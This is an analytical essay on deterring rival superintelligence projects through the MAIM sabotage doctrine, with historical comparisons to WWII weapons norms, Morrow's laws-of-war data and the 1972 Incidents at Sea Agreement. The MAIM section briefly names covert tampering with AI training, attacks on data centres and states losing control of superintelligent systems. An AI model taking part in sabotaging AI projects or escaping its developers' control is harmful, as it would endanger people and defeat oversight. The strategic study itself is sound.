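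The disagreement matters most when each government picks the measure that suits it. For example, one state might cut off another's chip supply and call this ordinary trade policy. The second state, judging by its losses, sees a serious attack. It responds by hacking the first state's power grid, which it considers restrained because the power stays on. The first state, judging by the means, sees a jump from commerce to sabotage. Each believes that it has been moderate and that the other has escalated. Rivals have mostly avoided such spirals in cyberspace so far, even though they have no shared ladder.

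Duration further complicates the ranking. The intrusion has the mildest effects only until the intruders use their access, and they could then cause a blackout without a new break-in to warn the victim. Kahn ranked the worldwide embargo above "barely nuclear war" because of its "continuing nature". By that reasoning, an intruder who keeps access for years has done something more serious than one who leaves the same day, and the fact that AI power is slow and constant is a reason to rank it higher.

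### A ladder for attacking AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a ladder for conflicts in which states try to stop each other from developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ladder starts with espionage against a rival's AI projects, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training so that the finished model performs poorly. The next rungs are open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical attacks on the data centres. The top rung is broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

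This ladder ranks acts by means and visibility, so it has the same weakness as the first row of the table. It places a covert change to training data that delays the rival by a year below an open attack that delays it by a weekend.

The ladder is part of a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. According to the theory, a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate every other state and even be able to disarm a nuclear power. A state that lost control of its own system could destroy everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to success, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. The most likely trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help and each generation designs the next.

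The name copies mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that neither nuclear power will strike first because the other could still strike back. The mechanism is different, as a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes clear. In a nuclear standoff, suppose that a first strike costs I, and with probability π it disarms the enemy and wins a prize V. Otherwise the attacker suffers damage D. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must be worth at least

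V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, that comes to 102 if the strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy, and 910 if it has a one in ten chance. A first strike becomes less tempting as each side's weapons become more likely to survive it.

The model assumes that the winner of a race to build AI as capable as people dominates completely, so the loser cannot retaliate on a comparable scale. The loser is also ruined if the winner loses control of its AI, so waiting is not safe for either side. MAIM's supporters propose sabotaging the project before it is finished, in place of the missing second strike. Deterrence theorists call this denial, because the threat is that the act will fail. Punishment instead threatens the offender with retaliation after the act.

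Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would drift into this situation anyway and should work to keep it stable. They want states to agree on the steps of the ladder, build data centres far from cities, and learn to tell destabilising projects from data centres that only serve consumers.

### Can anyone see the trigger?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting advanced AI development, checked the plan against seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them concern the red line. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and the threatening state must be able to say clearly where the line is.

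A red line at fully automated AI research would be hard to monitor. It comes so late that little time may remain to react, and states approach it gradually, because each new model speeds up human researchers a little more. A company may move toward it without intending to, since a model that writes better software is probably also better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often improve it after training. Foreign intelligence services have to judge the model's abilities with less information than its developers have.

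MIRI also found the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line, and without them it cannot credibly threaten to punish the crossing.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argued that MAIM lacks the clarity that makes MAD work, because the red line is unclear, progress may be invisible, and the attacker may be impossible to identify. They added that opinion currently favours the racer, since training an AI model is seen as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. The saboteur may also be deterred by the threat of retaliation, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

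Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines the evidence that spies could gather. Chips and data centres are visible but can mislead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. An agency that counted only chips could miss the next such advance, or see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Arnold thought that fear of missing an advance would push governments towards false alarms, because a state that waits for better evidence may lose everything. Spying to get early warning is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal the technology and build superintelligence first.

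### Which objections survive

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both at the Center for AI Safety, defended MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They answered critics that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argued that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear reply, and although nobody has defined "enough", no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce duties to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja added that many of the dangers critics describe come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

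This answers the objection that a red line must be precise, but violations may still be hard to observe. Everybody can see that a blackout has happened, and the only vagueness is in how large it must be to bring a given response. An intelligence recursion, however, could be running in one rival's data centre while the others argued over whether it had begun. In the repeated game, a vague response to a visible act still lets rivals detect the violation, while a hidden act lowers the chance that they detect it at all. The grid's peaceful record is also weak evidence of deterrence, because rivals may have had no reason to attack it.

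Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest answer is that MAIM needs no retaliation because the sabotage comes first. Wildeford and Delaney had listed the doubtful chances of a retaliatory strike among its weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs no attribution either, because a state will fear sabotage whoever might carry it out. That works if the only aim is to make projects fail, but it fits less well with their claim that early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. A company whose training run fails will look for a software bug before it suspects a foreign government, and if it does suspect one, it has to guess which. Sabotage on the lowest rungs of the ladder is therefore the safest for the saboteur but the least useful for warning a rival.

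MIRI's doubt about the power of the threat also survives. Suppose that a project costs C, success would be worth G, and sabotage stops the project with probability s. Going ahead pays when

(1 − s)G > C

If a government thinks superintelligence is worth a hundred times what the project costs, sabotage has to work at least 99 percent of the time to deter it. MIRI doubts that it could. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of those it could have reached, and developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved copy. The more valuable MAIM's supporters say superintelligence would be, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter anyone from building it. States could compensate by threatening targets beyond AI, but that moves them from denial to punishment and brings a much greater risk of war.

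Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a rival determined to race. They argue that the threats would steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend heavily on protection, and that a rival that fortified its data centres and refused to talk would reveal its intentions. The last inference is shaky, because developers also need protection from criminals, and security added for that reason looks the same from outside as security added to keep out a rival government. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that MAIM depends on security in a narrow band, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to spy on and sabotage it.

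Better defences would also remove rungs from the escalation ladder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect well-funded projects to use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state that wanted to halt a project would have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. They think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could slow AI but not halt it, since better algorithms and hardware will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also point out that MAIM can restrain states only if they believe in it.

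### Since the first exchange

Few governments have said anything that would show such a belief. China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky 2026, *We're all going to die?*), but this complaint about hacking falls well short of a threat to disable American data centres. On the American side, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a deterrence strategy for AI a significant gap. It recommends a short public statement on theft of models and attacks on AI infrastructure, backed by a detailed classified plan. The statement would be deliberately vague about the response, as Hendrycks and Khoja would like, but would name acts that a victim might detect.

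*AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a hostile state could also hinder an AI project by stirring up local resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that supply them. Such a campaign might delay the project for as long as a cyberattack would, and it would look like a planning dispute to outsiders. It has no obvious place on the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

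Researchers who build AI also disagree about the trigger. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they split over whether red lines on automated research would work, and even supporters saw difficulties. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that worries people.

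MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, though this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Barnett and Scher suggest judging any such line by breakout time, the time a state would need to go secretly from permitted to forbidden AI. Rivals must be able to detect and stop the attempt within that time. Dismantling data centres would give them longer to do so.

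The simplest proposed trigger is the location of a data centre. Barnett and Scher raise the idea of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. A supporter of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, thought a state could threaten to sabotage any project building a large underground data centre. Whether a data centre is underground is a yes-or-no question, like which side of a river an army is on, and digging takes long enough for others to object. But the rule would also cover a bank that put its servers underground for safety, and it would miss a dangerous project spread across several ordinary buildings.

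## Comparative history: which bans on weapons held in war

The European powers entered the Second World War with rules, or attempts at rules, that submarines should spare merchant ships, bombers should spare cities, and nobody should use poison gas. Germany began loosening its submarine rules within weeks. By the end of 1940 Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities, but neither ever used gas on the battlefield. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro used this contrast in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) to test whether stronger norms produce more restraint.

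### Three measures of a norm

Legro measured a norm's strength in three ways. Specificity is how clearly the norm separates permitted from forbidden conduct. Durability is how long it has lasted and how well it has survived challenges. Concordance is how widely states accept it. He based his ratings on evidence from before 1939. Using wartime conduct would have made his argument circular, because states' compliance would have been both the evidence of a norm's strength and the thing that strength was meant to explain.

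| Norm | Specificity | Durability | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning | Medium | High | Very high |
| No chemical weapons | Very high | Low | Medium |
| No bombing of cities | Low | Low | Low |

A protocol signed in London in 1936 required a submarine to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. The norm had recovered from Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War. Even Nazi Germany accepted the protocol, and when unidentified submarines attacked shipping in 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, Britain and France organised naval patrols against them. But the term "merchant ship" was the weak point, because a freighter might carry a gun, sail in a convoy or radio the submarine's position to a warship.

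The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas against any target, which left little room to dispute what counted as a violation. But Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 and faced no serious penalty. The United States and Japan had not ratified the protocol, and several states that had ratified it reserved the right to use gas in response to a gas attack.

The norm against bombing cities barely existed as a rule. A 1907 treaty protected "undefended" towns, but governments disagreed about which cities those were. Negotiators at The Hague proposed a ban on terror bombing in 1922 and 1923, and a disarmament conference considered abolishing all air bombing in 1932 (Goddard and Larkin 2023, *‘The most humane of all weapons’*), but both proposals failed.

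If norm strength decided the matter, the submarine rule should have held best and the limits on bombing worst, with gas somewhere between.

### Eight wartime cases

Legro tested this against eight cases. In each, he asked whether a government wanted to keep the limit or break it, since a state that breaks a rule only after its enemy does may still have preferred restraint. He also tested a rival explanation, military culture, which is an armed service's beliefs about the proper way to fight. A navy that treats submarines as support for its battleships sees little value in using them against freighters, whether or not the law allows it.

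| Case | Norm strength predicts | Military culture predicts | What the state preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| British submarines | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| German submarines | Restraint | Violation | Violation |
| US submarines | Restraint | Restraint | Violation |
| British bombing | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| German bombing | Violation | Restraint | Restraint |
| British gas | Mixed | Restraint | Restraint |
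| German gas | Mixed | Restraint | Restraint |
| US gas | Mixed | Restraint | Restraint |
| **Matches** | **3.5 of 8** | **7 of 8** | |

A correct prediction scored one point. The gas norm was strong on one measure and weak on another, so its strength predicted neither restraint nor violation. Each gas case therefore scored half a point.

Culture was the better explanation because it could explain why two countries under the same rule behaved differently. Germany's submarine officers had prepared for a war against trade. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, one of them sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against orders, and Germany relaxed its restrictions on submarine attacks over the following months. British naval officers thought mainly in terms of battle fleets. The positions were reversed in the air, where the Royal Air Force had justified being a separate service by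 promising to win wars through bombing, while German doctrine gave more weight to supporting the army.

Legro's theory does not explain the American submarine case. The US Navy's culture also centred on the battle fleet, and its submariners had trained mostly to attack warships. Yet within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The strength of the norm does not explain the order either. A calculation of military advantage explains it better, because Japan depended on oil and food imported by sea. Germany had also been sinking merchant ships for two years, so little of the norm was left to protect.

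### How little eight cases can prove

Some of the gap between norm strength's 3.5 and culture's 7 comes from the scoring. Five of the eight cases ended in a preference for restraint, so predicting restraint every time would score 5, more than norm strength did. Culture does better than that constant prediction by two cases, German submarines and British bombing.

The result also depends on how the three measures combine. Suppose a high rating predicts restraint, a low rating predicts violation and a medium rating earns half a point. Durability alone then scores 2 of 8, concordance alone scores 3.5 and specificity alone scores 5.5, with 3 points from gas, 1.5 from submarines and 1 from bombing. Specificity's advantage depends almost entirely on gas, and choosing that measure alone relies on hindsight, so the score is weak evidence that clear rules for AI would hold.

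The gas ban cannot show whether a clear rule makes a ban hold. It had the clearest rule and it held, but every army involved also disliked the weapon, which was slow to use and awkward for mobile troops. Each side also knew that the other could retaliate, and "no gas" was an obvious focal point. Any of these factors could explain why the ban held. The three gas cases are also almost a single case, since Britain, Germany and the United States were watching one another.

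Some of the individual verdicts are also debatable. Germany's bombing of Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940 counts as restraint only if attacks in support of an advancing army are different from bombing cities. In 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. Changing one verdict would lower culture's score to 6 of 8.

Newer research supports Legro's emphasis on the military but makes it harder to treat culture and norms as rival explanations. Goddard and Larkin studied American arguments about air power between the wars. At first, some air officers claimed that terrorising civilians was the moral choice because it would end wars quickly or deter them. They dropped this argument in the 1930s, once better bombers and bombsights made it plausible to aim at particular factories. Precision bombing gave them a mission of their own that did not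 openly challenge the army and navy, and they defended it by saying it spared civilians. In this account, the doctrine came first and strengthened the norm against bombing civilians.

It also changed the test for respecting the norm from whether civilians died to whether the air force had followed a precision doctrine. American officers could therefore believe they were respecting the norm during campaigns that killed enormous numbers of civilians. Armies may likewise accept a norm of "human oversight" for AI targeting and satisfy it with a procedure, regardless of what happens to the people being bombed.

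### Rules written before the weapons

Proposed AI rules often cover things that states have barely begun to do. The closest precedents are the declarations governments signed at The Hague in 1899. Sawers (2017) examined these bans as rules written before the weapons were in wide use, and found that they restrained little in the First World War.

The wording of the declaration on gas shows one reason. It covered only projectiles designed solely to spread poisonous gas, the delivery method its drafters could imagine. In the first large gas attack, near Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine to the French lines, so they could say that they had fired no projectile. The declaration would also stop binding anyone once a country that had not signed it joined the war.

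The declaration against dropping explosives from balloons had a different weakness. It lasted only five years, partly because an American delegate argued that future aircraft might be accurate enough to make bombing more humane. Germany and France declined to renew it in 1907. By then airships and aeroplanes were starting to look useful, and the states best able to build them were least interested in a ban.

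Armies mostly obeyed the third declaration, which banned bullets that expand inside the body. Britain had already used such bullets in India, and ordinary rifle bullets also put soldiers out of action, so governments knew they were giving up little. The drafters of an early ban may therefore describe the wrong thing, and a state's signature reveals little when nobody yet knows how much the weapon will matter.

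### Which laws of war states keep

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has studied compliance with the laws of war across far more cases. He presented his data in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University, and published the finished study as a book in 2014. The data cover wars between states from 1899 to 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow rated how well each side kept the rules on a given issue, such as prisoners of war.

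Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance and 32 percent showed high compliance, meaning that violations were only minor or infrequent. Compliance was low in 21 percent, and violations were both serious and frequent in 6 percent. In over 90 percent of cases, enemies' compliance differed by at most one of these four levels.

The issue made more difference than any other factor. From best kept to worst, the rules ranked as follows:

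1. Chemical and biological weapons
2. Armistices and ceasefires
3. Conduct on the high seas
4. Aerial bombing
5. Protection of cultural property
6. Treatment of the wounded
7. Prisoners of war
8. Treatment of civilians

Morrow explains the order by how easily individuals can break a rule on their own. A soldier can't use gas unless his commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. Violations by individuals act like the false alarms in the repeated game. The other side sees a murdered prisoner and has to guess whether the killing was ordered, and a wrong guess can start a cycle of retaliation that neither government wanted.

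Centralised control makes a violation easier to interpret but does not stop a government that has decided to break the rule. When soldiers acted on their own, their state's compliance was still high in about two-thirds of cases. When the violations were state policy, compliance was low or worse in close to three-fifths of cases. Germany's submarine campaign was one of these state-policy cases.

The ranking also favors the chemical ban. Morrow assumed that every country could have made chemical weapons, so a country that never had any counts as complying, whereas a country without an air force is left out of the bombing figures. The chemical ban may still deserve first place, but its lead is probably smaller than it looks.

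Morrow's results bear on two of Legro's measures, including concordance, for which ratification is a rough guide. Ratification mattered most when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Enemies then responded more strongly to each other's violations and complied somewhat more. On the four issues where individuals had least scope to break the rules, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of cases when both had ratified and in 37 percent when neither had. But once violations began on those issues, having ratified did not improve compliance. Morrow (2007) found in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that democracies kept the rules better if they had ratified them, while ratification alone changed little for other governments.

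Clear rules mattered less than Morrow expected. He thought they would help enemies tell a deliberate breach from an accident, but when both sides had ratified a treaty, they responded to legally doubtful acts about as strongly as to clear violations. This finding is weak, because only ten cases involved both a jointly ratified treaty and a real legal dispute. His finding that one-sided restraint is rare has better support. He found only seven cases in which a side chose to keep a rule while its enemy often committed serious violations, and all seven concerned the treatment of wounded soldiers.

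Violations also tended to stay within their own category. If enemies had routinely punished the abuse of prisoners by attacking civilians, for example, unusually bad conduct by one side on one issue would go with unusually bad conduct by the other side on another. Only one of 28 such pairings showed a statistically significant link at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce. This test can't rule out individual acts of revenge across categories, but it suggests that one limit can collapse without bringing down the rest. For AI, that is a reason to negotiate separate rules for separate kinds of conduct instead of one rule covering everything.

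In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book, the law professor Adam Chilton doubted how far its results apply to the future. Most wars now take place within countries, and Morrow studied only wars between them. His explanation also depends on ratification showing what a state is willing to do, but ratification shows little when nearly every state has ratified, as with the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Nazi racial policy may also explain the book's example of Germany's prisoners. About 4 percent of the western prisoners died, against 57 percent of the Soviet ones. The Soviet Union had not ratified the relevant treaty, but the result would probably have been much the same if it had.

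### Two AI norms on the same scale

Legro's measures can also rate norms that are still forming. Two candidates are that humans, not AI, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that states should not use AI to run interference campaigns in each other's elections. The table also includes individuals' scope to break the rule and the culture of the organisations that would have to keep it, two factors that predicted conduct better than Legro's measures did.

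| | Human control over nuclear launch | No AI-run interference in elections |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Medium | Low |
| Durability | Low | Low |
| Concordance | Medium | Low |
| Scope for individual violations | Very small | Very large |
| Culture of the organisations involved | Mostly favours restraint | Mostly favours violation |

Like the submarine rule, the launch norm gets a medium rating for specificity because its central case is clear but its limits are disputed. A ban on machines launching missiles without a human decision is easy to understand. It is harder to say whether a president is in control if he has six minutes to decide and relies on an AI system that has already analysed the radar data and recommended a strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends an outright ban on AI launch decisions,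 but either a ban or tight technical limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy. It also finds that existing proposals lack technical detail and international commitment.

The norm of human control over nuclear launches rates low on durability because it is new. People have controlled launches since 1945, but for most of that time no machine could plausibly have replaced them, so that record is little evidence of how the norm would hold up under pressure. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the norm only in 2024. It rates medium on concordance because several nuclear powers have endorsed it in statements but none has accepted it in a treaty. Morrow's results suggest that a treaty would help, though mainly by strengthening each side's response if the other cheated.

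These ratings look much like those of the gas ban in 1939, except that the rule is less precise. The other two factors are also similar. Only a government can connect an AI system to its missiles, so a rogue officer or a private company is unlikely to break the norm by accident. Commanders guard their authority over nuclear weapons, as armies of the 1930s guarded their preferred ways of fighting. But pressure for speed could make AI advice routine before anybody decides that it should be.

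The comparison with the gas ban is weak because violations would be harder to detect. Soldiers know when an enemy has gassed them, and they can retaliate. If a state quietly handed launch decisions to software, its rivals would see nothing until the missiles flew, and they would then retaliate for the missiles rather than for the use of software. Morrow found that the prospect of a reply in kind gives enemies one motive to keep the rules, though it often fails. That prospect can do little here, so the norm depends more than the gas ban did on each government's own reluctance, which is probably strong.

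The election norm resembles the rule against bombing cities. Governments agree in general terms that meddling is wrong, just as they once agreed that bombers should spare civilians, but they disagree about what counts as meddling. Depending on who is complaining, it could include a foreign broadcaster using AI to translate its news, an embassy paying for a voter education campaign, or a network of automated accounts posing as local citizens. Governments could also dispute whether an operation is "AI-run", because people choose the targets and may edit the messages. The law professor Eric Posner, writing about Morrow's book, noted that cooperation can break down when rules are unclear and that it is difficult to make them precise in advance. Here the difficulty is partly political, because a government that defines interference broadly enough to cover a rival's conduct may also cover its own.

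Durability is low because states interfered in foreign elections long before AI, and few faced serious consequences. Concordance is low because the states that would have to accept the norm disagree about what they would be giving up. The norm does even worse on Morrow's measure. A party activist, a marketing firm or a teenager with a chatbot can run fake accounts without any government's knowledge, so a victim would struggle to tell whether a government was responsible, as in the case of the murdered prisoner but on a much larger scale. The organisations best able to keep the norm are intelligence agencies, whose work includes covert influence.

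A narrower rule, such as a ban on altering vote counts, would rate better because there would be little dispute about what it covers, and few people outside a state's own service could break it. But it would not cover persuasion, which is most of what AI makes easier.

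## Case study: the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and rules for constant contact

On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed rules, written by their navies, for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. Those meetings were going to continue with or without an agreement, so the aim was more modest than that of the gas ban and the submarine rule, which prohibited certain acts outright. AI power also keeps rivals in daily contact, which makes this agreement a closer precedent for it than any weapons ban.

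### Mock attacks and real collisions

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy grew quickly from a coastal force into one that could follow American fleets far from home, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. The two navies shadowed each other to gather intelligence and treated it as a game. Captains cut across a rival ship's bow, aimed guns and missile launchers at it, and shone searchlights onto its bridge. Pilots flew low over the other side's decks. Soviet ships also steered into the path of American carriers, which have to hold a steady course while aircraft take off and land.

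In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. Mock attacks carried a worse danger than accidents, because a captain could not tell a mock attack from a real one until the attacker turned away, and if he waited to find out, he might lose his ship.

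The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit later that month.

The main dispute was over whether to set a minimum distance between ships and aircraft. The Soviets wanted one, and the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. The Americans prevailed, and the U.S. Naval Institute records a promise that the two sides could revisit the matter later. A fixed distance would have limited American surveillance, and every captain would have known exactly how close he was entitled to go.

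### What the agreement required

Ships had to stay well clear of each other under the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions. They could not manoeuvre in ways that hindered the other side's formations, a rule that protected carriers during flight operations. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) also lists a rule for surveillance ships, which could stay as long as they liked if they kept far enough away to avoid a collision and did not hamper or endanger the ships they were watching.

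The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights on them. In the repeated game, this kind of rule reduces false alarms. When mock attacks were common, a launcher swinging towards a ship was usually harmless, but once both navies have given them up, the same movement is a useful warning.

The agreement also set up ways for the two navies to communicate. Ships used standard signals, for instance to announce that they were towing survey equipment. FAS describes three further duties. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of any planned action that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies reported incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, so one could complain to the other without a public quarrel. The two sides also met every year to review the agreement.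 The first review led to a May 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

The agreement's big omission, made at American insistence, was rules for encounters between submarines. A submarine is useful because its location is secret, so no navy will reveal it by signaling. The agreement therefore regulated only contacts that both sides could already see.

The central standard, "well clear", survived even though it is the kind of vague limit that Schelling expected to fail. The reasons help show when a bright line is necessary. Both crews saw every encounter, often photographed it and knew whose ship it was. The yearly meetings let officers argue over particular cases until they roughly agreed on what "well clear" meant. A captain who edged 50 metres closer also won nothing that his country could keep, so salami tactics brought little reward.

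### Did it work?

FAS reports that in 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman described incidents as far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He had little political reason to flatter the Soviets, since he was a leading advocate of a larger fleet to fight them. But his remark included no figures, and a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because navies recorded the incidents they chose to protest.

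The agreement's record in crises is better evidence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, about 150 American and Soviet naval vessels shadowed each other in the Mediterranean for weeks without exchanging fire. The agreement also survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, after which almost all other relations between the two governments worsened.

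The agreement did not stop harassment altogether. In the spring of 1980 the American ship *Harlan County* went to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet antisubmarine exercises. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the United States alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow on 12 May, which the invasion of Afghanistan had already put in doubt.

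The agreement gave the United States a list of dated complaints and a person to hand them to, at a time when Soviet behaviour was getting worse and American patience was running out. This fell short of compliance, but it kept a dispute about seamanship from becoming one about whether the Soviets were preparing to fight.

The 1988 incidents in the Black Sea exposed another limit of the 1972 agreement. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed. The two governments disagreed over whether the Americans had a right to be there, and the agreement did not address this because it covered conduct on the high seas. They settled the legal question separately in 1989.

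At least three other explanations could account for the decline in incidents. The 1972 agreement arrived with détente, the warming of relations between the two governments, which might have led them to restrain their captains without it. The Soviet navy was also maturing. It had only recently learned to operate far from home and presumably got better at it, and as its ships spread around the world, it had more to lose if neither side followed rules. Finally, governments tend to sign safety agreements after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the next few years would probably have been calmer anyway.

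Détente is the easiest of these explanations to test, because it ended. If good relations had caused the drop in incidents, the number should have returned to its old level in the early 1980s. Lehman's remark dates from 1985, after the worst of that period, and the cluster of incidents in April 1980 looks like a brief rise, not a return to the level of the 1960s. The effect of the Soviet navy's maturing is much harder to separate from that of the agreement, since both pushed incidents down over the same years. The navy's maturing may even explain why Moscow signed.

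Other governments evidently thought the agreement worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements that Greece and Portugal made with Moscow, and one that Turkey signed as late as 2004. In June 1989 Washington and Moscow extended the approach beyond their navies. The *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, and interference with command and control networks that could harm people or equipment. The clause on interference is probably the closest Cold War diplomacy came to a rule about hostile software.

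### Why it has worked less well with China

The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in January 1998. It set up consultations between their defence establishments but, unlike the 1972 agreement, contained no rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew of 24 for eleven days.

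In 2014 more than twenty navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which recommends signals and safe conduct but is voluntary. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In August 2022 China called off the consultations under its 1998 agreement with the United States, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. They did not resume until 2024.

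Soviet and American ships followed each other all over the world, so a rule that protected one side's surveillance also protected the other's. China, by contrast, objects to American surveillance off its own coast. It harasses American ships and aircraft to make those missions more dangerous, and a rule that made the missions safe would make them easier to continue. By accepting such a rule, China would give up its main tool for opposing the surveillance.

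*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* reached a similar conclusion from the American side, arguing against copying the 1972 agreement. It pointed out that the Soviet navy had operated worldwide, that existing collision rules were enough, and that China had broken earlier promises. The first point is the strongest. The point about broken promises is weaker, because the Soviets broke theirs in the Barents Sea and the agreement was still useful.

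For AI, the test is whether both rivals engage in an activity and intend to continue it. Cyber espionage meets this test, since all the major powers spy on one another this way. Limits on chip sales do not, because the United States imposes them and China wants them lifted. A safety agreement about chip controls would offer Beijing as little as one about surveillance flights.

### Proposals for AI incidents

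In 2021, the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre extended the 1972 idea to autonomous systems. They suggested an international agreement on incidents involving these systems, mainly at sea and in the air, because when a drone behaves oddly, the other side has to guess whether a human intended it. The machines in their example are visible, and most of the old rules would still apply, since a drone ship can keep clear of a destroyer as easily as a crewed ship can.

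In September 2026 two participants in a long-running US-China expert dialogue went further and proposed limits on software, in papers described by AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted red lines against AI attacking nuclear command systems on its own, with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

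Sisson's rule depends on who gives the order, which the victim of an intrusion cannot see. The rule could still be valuable as a discipline each government imposes on itself, and a government could cite it when disowning an attack. The 1989 agreement's clause on command and control networks was easier to apply because it depended on the harm, regardless of who ordered it.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that a defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side's systems would treat the response as an attack. Over a hotline, one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

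The United States and China already have a military crisis line, but its record is poor. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes, before those leaders had settled on one.

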